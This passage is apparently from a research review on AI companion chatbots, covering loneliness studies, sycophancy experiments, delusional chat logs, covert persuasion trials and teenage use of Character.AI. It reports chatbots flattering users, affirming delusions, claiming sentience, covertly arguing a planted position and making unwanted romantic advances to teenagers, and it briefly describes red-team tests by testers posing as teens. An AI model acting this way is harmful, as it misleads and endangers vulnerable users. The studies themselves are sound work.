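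Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy and less intensive users at the start. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's probability of returning from their answers to the first survey and the number of Prolific tasks they had successfully completed. If that probability is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the height of the normal curve, the correction term is

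λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

The term λ is about 1.02 for someone with a 37% chance of returning and 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance. People who return despite a low chance of doing so probably have some unrecorded reason, such as more free time. If that reason also affects well-being, adding λ to the equation for well-being can remove the resulting bias. For this to work well, the number of completed tasks should affect whether people return but not their well-being. That is debatable, since someone who spends every evening on paid surveys may see fewer friends.

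### What Character.AI users said and wrote

In an earlier paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, the same research group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI at a single point in time. Of these, 237 also donated their chats. Only 12% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 4,664 donated sessions, 80% involved emotional or social support and 68% involved romantic role-play.

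People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of well-being than others who used them equally intensively. (The paper's coefficients are labelled as standardised, but the baseline score of 4.57 fits the original scale.) Overall, though, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. The group later found the opposite in its year-long study. One possible reason for the positive association is that the measure of intensity includes being proud to tell people about one's chatbots, which happier people may find easier.

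In the study, the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. The gap widened because heavy users with other purposes had higher well-being than light ones. For these users, well-being was 0.30 higher for each additional unit of intensity. For companionship users, the difference was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so heavy users had about the same well-being as light ones.

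The pattern is clearer for self-disclosure, where each extra unit went with well-being that was 0.30 lower among companionship users and 0.08 higher among the others. Both this result and the one for intensity depend on classifying as companionship users the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. Neither appeared when the researchers instead classified users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

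The chats give reason to doubt that disclosure caused the unhappiness. Of the conversations in which users disclosed most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user remembered being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Pain of that kind began long before the user talked to Character.AI. The users who donated their chats were also not typical. They had lower well-being than other participants and were more willing to disclose, according to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

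### How relief and decline can both be true

A chatbot can make someone feel better every evening and still leave her lonelier by the end of the year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her loneliness is 50 out of 100 and that each chat lowers it by 5 points until the next morning. Because she now chats on evenings when she used to see friends, her usual level rises by one point a month. After eight months it is 58, and a chat lowers it only to 53, which is still higher than before she began using the chatbot.

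This mechanism is possible, but no study has yet tested all of it. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support the idea that chatbots bring relief and that this relief does not accumulate. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the loss of human contact, but it tested assistants rather than companion chatbots. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports both tendencies in one group over three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The study was short and observational, and a stricter version of its statistical model failed to produce a solution.

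Whether a companion chatbot helps also depends on what it replaces. It may be better than an evening alone with YouTube and worse than an evening with a friend. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if there is nothing else but are a poor substitute for meals. Chatbots can sometimes lead people back to human company. In another experiment by Dunn's team, participants who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation with someone were more likely to go on to have it.

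If a company measured the woman's mood only before and after each chat, it would see a 5-point improvement every time. It could intend to relieve loneliness and never learn that her usual level of loneliness was rising. A company that wanted to replace her friends could produce the same figures. None of these studies show which kind of company made a chatbot, because the researchers measured users, not what the designers knew or wanted. Zhang and colleagues could not even tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during their year-long study.

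### Who gains and who loses

People with few close ties are more likely to seek companionship from Character.AI and to confide in it, but it is less clear that doing so harms them more than other people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the single survey, emphasises the low well-being of users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. In that survey, companionship use and a small network were each associated with lower well-being, so users with both tended to be worse off. But the association with companionship use was about the same whatever the size of the network, which gives no sign that isolation made companionship more harmful.

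The survey also found that the link between a large network and well-being was weaker among intensive chatbot users. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use may erode the benefits of human relationships. But the same figures mean that intensive use went with a larger gain in well-being among people with small networks (0.36 per unit) than among people with large ones (0.14), so chatbots may be making up for something that isolated users lack. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, similarly found that companionship use went with lower loneliness, especially among people with fewer human connections.

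Time spent using a chatbot is a poor predictor of risk on its own. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. People's reasons for using a chatbot, and whether they could manage without it, may matter more. In the Guangzhou survey, among people who used AI for companionship, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even after adjustment for how often they used it.

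Closeness to a chatbot does not have to mean loneliness, however. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, using measures such as how useful they found it and how much it felt like part of themselves. About three-quarters of them were describing a general-purpose assistant. The table orders the groups from least to most attached, with average scores from 1 to 7:

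| Group | Share of users | Feeling close and cared for | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The most attached group, which had only about 30 people, was the least lonely. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in feeling close and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The closeness measure asked how interacting with the AI affected those feelings, so people with a close bond scored higher on it, as expected. The AI may have relieved the most attached group's loneliness, or people with good human relationships may also find it easier to grow close to a chatbot.

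## How chatbots change what users believe

A companion chatbot can affect what users believe about themselves and the people close to them, about the wider world, and about the chatbot. A user may become surer that she was right to stop speaking to her sister, that she has made a discovery in physics, or that the program she is talking to has feelings. Other people can correct some of these beliefs more easily than others. A physicist can check the discovery, but the chatbot has only the user's account of the quarrel. (On feelings, the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer manner made people somewhat more inclined to think AI conscious.)

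### Agreement and the certainty of being right

The best-studied influence on users' beliefs about themselves is sycophancy, which training on users' approval tends to produce. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

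The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 2,405 US adults. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that took their side or opposed them. The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed people's ratings, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

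| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a reply that agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. People nevertheless rated the agreeing replies as better and trusted their source more.

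A friendly tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did believing that the reply came from a person or an AI. For these outcomes, a companion's affectionate style may therefore matter less than whether it agrees with the user. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because making a model warmer also tends to make it more sycophantic.

The comparison group makes these results harder to interpret. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the opposing chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference in certainty between the two groups could exist because agreement made people more certain, because criticism made them less certain, or both. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because participants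 often took neutral replies as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, including questionable decisions such as neglecting sleep. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

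Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may come from the criticism in their comparison group. The effect would still matter. If someone takes a quarrel to a chatbot instead of to a friend who would have told her to apologise, she misses the friend's criticism.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. In another of the experiments, with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic version expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand it would take more effort. These effects are small, and the measure of satisfaction was exploratory. They suggest that a chatbot can lower a user's opinion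 of her friends without criticizing them, by changing what she compares them with.

### How a delusional belief can grow

A delusion is a belief that a person does not give up despite contrary evidence. Since 2025, news reports have used the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, though it is not an established diagnosis.

Such a belief could grow in small steps. Suppose a user suggests that a pattern she has noticed might be a new law of physics. The model praises the idea and elaborates on it, perhaps naming it and describing its implications. She takes the added detail as support and returns with a bolder claim. The earlier exchange is still in the conversation or in the chatbot's memory, so the model builds on the bolder claim. After a few weeks the theory may be very elaborate, although no one has tested it. The literature review *The Parallel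 Consultation* describes a similar proposal, an "amplification spiral", in which sycophancy combines with personalised replies and the model's adoption of the user's language.

Confidence can grow this way even in someone who reasons carefully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports, from both theory and experiment, that information shaped by a user's own hypothesis makes her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user gives her theory a 1% chance of being right. She assumes that the chatbot endorses 80% of true theories and 40% of false ones. Each endorsement then doubles the odds:

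new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.4)

Suppose a user thinks her theory has a 1% chance of being true and doubles the odds each time a chatbot endorses it. Ten endorsements raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot endorses every theory, its agreement is no evidence that hers is true. She also mistakenly counts ten replies from one model as ten independent opinions. The calculation explains growing confidence, but not why some people hold on to a belief after friends and experts have shown it to be false. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that this happens because a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the model's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

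The most detailed evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people whose delusions developed or deepened in conversation with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Moore, Anthis and colleagues used a language model to classify all 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it implied or claimed that it was sentient.

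Beliefs about the chatbot and about the world often developed together. One user, who later died by suicide, came to believe that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after romantic messages. Romance may have prolonged them, or users may bring up romance in conversations that would have been long anyway.

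In the logs, chatbots affirmed and elaborated on delusional ideas. The logs don't show how often this happens to other users, because many of the 19 people came from a support group and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that sycophancy is almost as common in the chats of users who never become deluded. If it is, differences in the users or in how long they talk must partly explain why only some become deluded.

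### How often it happens, and whether chatbots cause it

Medical records give a rough idea of how often clinicians see such cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. This is probably an undercount, since it includes only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot use and recorded it.

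OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Bergson and colleagues say their own figure "converges" with this one, but theirs covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers users in a single week and includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

Neither figure covers companion apps separately. Their users may be at greater risk, since Chu and colleagues linked companion forums to other Reddit communities by shared members and found that 40.8% of those links were to mental health communities.

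The Vanderbilt researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. One case fitted no category. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so chatbots may be most harmful when an illness is just beginning. The researchers placed no cases in the category for delusions that patient and chatbot had developed together. The chat logs seem to show such delusions, but clinical notes rarely record conversations in enough detail to reveal them.

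Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That fits the idea that a sycophantic model made matters worse, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them.

Individual case reports usually can't rule out causes other than the chatbot. In Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the chatbot appeared to confirm a man's delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had brought on his manic episode. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, which makes an influence more plausible, but she also had a fever and had not been sleeping, and her doctors investigated physical causes. A 19-year-old in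 Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, already had delusions when he began spending most evenings with an AI, and he improved little on medication.

Debates over whether chatbots "cause" psychosis often confuse whether they can make a healthy person ill with whether they can make an existing illness worse. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence cannot establish either effect. The case for worsening is stronger because, in the chat logs, chatbots supplied details that became part of people's delusions. On current evidence, onset in a previously healthy person looks rare. Researchers could find out whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first by following people at risk of psychosis and collecting their chats before anyone becomes ill.

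### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

None of this evidence suggests that a company wanted its users to become deluded. Persuasion experiments test intended influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could change its users' minds without the users noticing.

Researchers built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, recruited registered voters in three US states, and paid them to have at least ten conversations with it a week. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. In the covert group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used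 the unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and the open effect was 0.36. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

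The covert assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform. But a lack of opportunities does not fully explain the result. Among people who encountered an argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A passing mention, typically about 54 words, seems to persuade people much less than a full discussion.

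Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it. If a company made its assistant argue more forcefully, users would be more likely to notice.

### Open persuasion against human experts

AI can be more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The humans included world-champion debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. On British policy questions, the AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at persuading people to donate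 part of a £1 bonus to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

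Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Open persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

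### Why beliefs about oneself may be different

Users often talk to companion chatbots about their own lives, so a companion can comment on them without changing the subject. Most of the chats that Character.AI users donated to Zhang and colleagues involved emotional or social support. A company that wanted users to think less of their friends would have far more opportunities to influence them than Velez and colleagues' assistant had on the subject of basic income. A user may also ask for the chatbot's opinion of her marriage, in which case a long reply would not seem out of place.

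Users are more likely to hear challenges to their political opinions than to their account of a private quarrel. They hear opposing political views from the news and from people they know, but the only other person who knows what happened in the quarrel may be someone they no longer speak to.

Another difference is that the chatbots in the basic income experiment argued against people's existing views, while a sycophantic companion pushes people further the way they already lean. How well such reinforcement works is uncertain, even in politics. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it even when the model had instructions to strengthen those views. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made political views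 more extreme.

These differences make it risky to apply the 1-point result to companions. But they don't show that covert influence on users' beliefs about themselves would be large, because nobody in these studies tried to produce it.

### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

People may plausibly be more easily persuaded by a companion they are attached to. They often take advice from those they trust, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment with imagined conflicts, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw its source as more objective. But trusting a source's objectivity is different from being fond of it, since someone may love a companion while knowing that it always takes her side.

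There is only weak evidence that chatbots have more influence on people who already trust them. In the covert experiment, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy did not depend on people's earlier trust in AI advice.

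Some results count against a large role for closeness. A friendly tone did not make agreement more convincing in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and the AI that beat the debaters had no prior relationship with the people it persuaded. But a friendly tone in a single reply is very different from months of companionship. Even the covert experiment, with its four weeks of preparation, raised average trust in the assistant only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

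None of these experiments measured how well a companion persuades people who are already attached to it. A direct test would randomly assign people to a warm or a reserved companion for several months, check that the warm one had produced more attachment, and then have both present the same argument in the same words. If more users of the warm companion then said they agreed, researchers would still need to find out whether those users had accepted the argument or were only reluctant to disagree with a companion they liked.

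## Effects on children and teenagers

Researchers have tested chatbots' influence almost entirely on adults, although teenagers are more likely to use chatbots. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% of the 1,458 US teenagers Pew Research Center surveyed in autumn 2025 had used one. A few months later, Gottfried and colleagues put the figure for US adults at 49%. The number of teenagers who use chatbots for company is less certain, and the effect on them is even less certain.

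### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

The usual baseline is a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. In the survey, 72% had tried an AI companion, over half used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for emotional support, friendship or romantic role-play (Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring AI Companions Together*). The survey defined AI companions broadly, including ChatGPT or Claude when a young person uses them to talk about their day, share feelings or role-play (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025, *I am here for you*).

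Later surveys give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew Research Center asked about separate purposes, including casual conversation, and *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites the same survey's figure for emotional support. The Washington Times (2026) describes a RAND Corporation study of young people who ask chatbots for help when they are upset. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity. Common Sense Media's newest survey, summarised in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), counts chatbots and companions together.

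| Survey | Who took part | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever tried an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Pew, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | US middle and high school students | Use chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |
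| RAND, 2026 | US, 12–21 | Have asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot or companion in their free time | 77% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 16 countries, 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The wording of a survey question alone can change a figure by 20 points. In one Common Sense Media survey from 2026, 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used or interacted with some form of AI. In its later survey of the same age group, 65% had used AI in their free time. Use also rises with age, from 36% of nine-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds. The Jed Foundation's high figure may also reflect its sample of students, who came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity (*JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

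RAND's study is the most useful for showing a trend, because a similar survey a year earlier put the share at 13.1%. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of these users had told nobody and nearly 43% sought such advice at least monthly. So about 12% of all 12- to 21-year-olds have sought such advice from a chatbot without telling anyone, and about 8% do so at least monthly. The table has no separate figures for apps such as Character.AI.

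Most teenagers do not seem strongly drawn to chatbots. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". This was the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey. Many of them presumably use AI for homework, so the 11% figure is weak evidence about the minority who talk to a companion every night.

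In Gallup's survey, young people who use AI for company are lonelier on average, and in the Jed Foundation's survey, students who turn to it in distress report worse mental health. Neither survey can show whether these problems came before or after the AI use. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told OPB that preliminary data suggest unhappy children seek out AI, and that using it may then make them unhappier. Folk and Dunn found a similar pattern in adults, with weaker evidence that using AI made them feel worse.

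### Reasons to expect stronger effects in adolescence

Teenagers are still learning to read other people and handle disagreements, and a companion that always gives in gives them little practice at either. They are unusually sensitive to what their peers think of them, so a chatbot's constant approval may affect them more. Their impulse control is also still developing, which may make it harder to stop using an app late at night. Kim and colleagues add that younger adolescents know less about how AI works and are more likely to treat a chatbot as a person.

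Kim and colleagues tested part of this argument with 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Everyone read two conversations in which a student complained that classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was affectionate and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it was kind but impersonal and pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the affectionate chatbot and 14% preferred the impersonal one. They rated the affectionate chatbot as more human-like (4.03 versus 3.30 out of 5) and felt emotionally closer to it (3.62 versus 2.83).

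The paper's claim that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful is doubtful. Helpfulness ratings differed by 0.41 points, more than the 0.31-point difference in trust that the researchers count as real, although the helpfulness difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for characteristics such as age.

The experiment shows that adolescents like warm chatbots, but Kirk and colleagues found much the same in adults. Only 53% of parents preferred the affectionate chatbot. However, the paper describes the parents' question both as a choice for their child and as a choice for themselves, and only the second would allow a fair comparison with adolescents. Among the adolescents, younger participants trusted the affectionate chatbot slightly more, but age explained only about 2% of the variation. Younger participants also rated the impersonal chatbot as more likeable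 and helpful, so they may have tended to give higher ratings to both chatbots.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that the affectionate style especially appeals to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred it scored 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9 for those who preferred the impersonal style, on a scale where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. But 51.3 is close to average, and the gap exists largely because the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the impersonal style scored below average. Those who preferred affection also had somewhat worse family relationships (46.6 against 51.9), while symptoms of depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

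The other two arguments remain largely untested with chatbots. Researchers would need to follow teenagers for years to show that companions hold back their social skills. To test the argument about impulse control, they would need to measure it first and then see who struggles to stop using the chatbots.

### Teenagers who say they cannot stop

The most detailed account of heavy use is *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a Drexel University study by Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026). The researchers searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". They used a language model to pick out posts that appeared to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, then removed irrelevant posts by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

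The researchers compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioural addiction:

| Sign | Most common form in the posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at using the app too much | 60 |
| Salience (the activity dominates a person's life) | Strong attachment to the characters | 43 |
| Withdrawal | Distress or anger at updates to the app | 22 |
| Relapse | Quitting and then returning | 15 |
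| Tolerance | Casual use that grew into something serious | 13 |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 13 |

Some of these teenagers were clearly in trouble and described skipping meals and classes, losing sleep, and giving up drawing or friends. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Namvarpour says the pattern suggests "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". The evidence for addiction is weaker. Anger at an update only loosely resembles withdrawal, and just five posts described thinking about the characters after quitting. Another five reported needing more use to feel satisfied. Each sign was counted separately, so the counts do not show how many teenagers had several at once.

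About a quarter of the posts gave emotional reasons for using the app, such as coping with distress (39 posts) or loneliness (24), and some teenagers had created a character to replace a missing or unkind parent. Only 18 posts mentioned creativity or entertainment. The most common reason for quitting or cutting back was realising that the app was doing harm (40 posts). In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less because of new friends, partners or other commitments, and in 17 they had left because stricter filters made the chatbots dull. Another 36 posts asked for advice on quitting.

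The study cannot show what share of teenage users become dependent, because its search terms selected people who already thought they had a problem. Calculating a rate would also require counting the teenagers who use the app without one. The sample also leaves out heavy users who see nothing wrong and those too ashamed to post. Because the posts were selected this way, the rarity of creative motives in them does not show that creative use is rare or safe. A larger follow-up by the Drexel group, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used 3,930 posts and found comfort, exploration of identity and practice for relationships alongside dependence. It also found that teenagers who knew the character was artificial could still feel guilt or grief over it.

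### Role-play, comfort and mischief

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of the same product from much the same period, gives a very different impression. It examines Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord, where fans introduce themselves and suggest features. Of 4,172 people who posted introductions, 2,088 gave their age as 13 to 17. That is half of everyone who posted an introduction and about 74% of those who disclosed an age, although the paper describes it as half of those who disclosed an age. Among the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character.

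The researchers then closely read 148 posts by under-18s. Many treated a "character" as a whole story with several parts. A 14-year-old who loved theatre had invented a troupe of travelling actors, and another teenager had developed a plot that ran to three books. Several said that role-play gave them ideas for stories they published elsewhere or improved their writing, though nobody measured the writing. They typically had a changing cast drawn from whatever show or game they currently liked, rather than one lasting companion.

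They also used characters for comfort, often during a specific, temporary difficulty such as a break-up, a period or a house move. One teenager who felt low talked to a favourite character and got the advice to speak to a friend at school. Others acted out real relationships with characters such as an annoying younger sister or a trio of friends who leave the user out. This could be useful practice for difficult conversations, but no study has tested whether it helps in real ones.

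Much of the play would alarm an adult. Teenagers insulted the chatbots to see how they would respond, staged crimes, and wrote "toxic" best friends and tragic soldiers because they wanted a good cry. When a chatbot upsets a teenager in such a story, it has the effect she intended. Blake and colleagues do not claim that all such play is harmless.

The teenagers' complaints are more worrying. Characters turned romantic without being asked to, including a foster father who kept touching a 16-year-old character and siblings who tried to kiss the user's character. A 13-year-old objected that every character became jealous, whatever its description said. In these cases, the chatbot behaved in ways that neither the character's writer nor the user wanted. Blake and colleagues suggest biased training data, the company's system prompt or poor memory as causes. If the training data is the cause, the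 romance is a side effect, but the company could have come to expect it from posts like these on its own server.

The Discord sample has its own bias, because Discord attracts enthusiasts, and people introducing themselves to other fans have little reason to mention failing grades. Even so, 15% of the 13- to 17-year-olds mentioned a mental health concern. Neither this study nor Drexel's describes the typical teenage user, but together they show that hours of use are a poor measure of harm, since a teenager who spends an evening with a chatbot may be writing a novel or avoiding everyone she knows.

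### Researchers posing as teenagers

In 2025, researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm lab, which works on technology and mental health, posed as teenagers to talk to Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. They easily got the chatbots to discuss sex, self-harm, violence and drug use, and Common Sense Media advised that nobody under 18 should use such companions. Later that year, the researchers tested the general-purpose assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which mostly responded well to a single explicit statement of distress but often missed warning signs spread across a longer conversation.

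Such tests can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often teenagers run into the failure, because the testers were adults who steered the conversation towards it. The complaints on Discord provide some evidence of how often this happens, since those teenagers had not sought the sexual advances they received. The tests also cannot show how a real teenager would be affected, and their results go out of date quickly. Character.AI, for example, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025.

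### How researchers could study minors ethically

The four-week trial of warm and reserved chatbots, the farewell experiments, the studies of sycophantic advice and the year-long surveys of loneliness all recruited adults. Nobody knows whether a 14-year-old would become more attached to a warm chatbot than an adult would, or tire of it sooner.

Gupta and colleagues questioned whether they should study teenagers on Character.AI at all, and then worked with 11 families for four weeks. Parents and teenagers aged 13 to 15 explored the app together before the teenagers used it alone, with daily family check-ins and rules that each family had written. A few implicitly sexual exchanges happened despite these precautions. The study shows how families make sense of a companion, but it had no comparison group, and only one of the teenagers had used a companion before.

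It would be hard to justify giving a lonely teenager an affectionate chatbot to see whether she becomes attached, but easier to justify reducing her exposure to one she already uses. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion chatbot and randomly assign half of them to a less relationship-seeking version of it, or to a gradual break from it, with a clinician on call and the right to leave at any time. The break should be gradual because some of the teenagers in the Drexel study were distressed when characters suddenly disappeared. If the effect on loneliness were 0.10 standard deviations, as Zhao and colleagues found when adults gave up AI assistants, researchers would need about 1,570 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if they also measured loneliness beforehand.

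Consent is a harder problem than sample size. Researchers normally need a parent's permission, but most young people who ask chatbots for help when upset have told nobody about it. Requiring permission would exclude many of the teenagers most relevant to the study, or force them to reveal what they had kept private.

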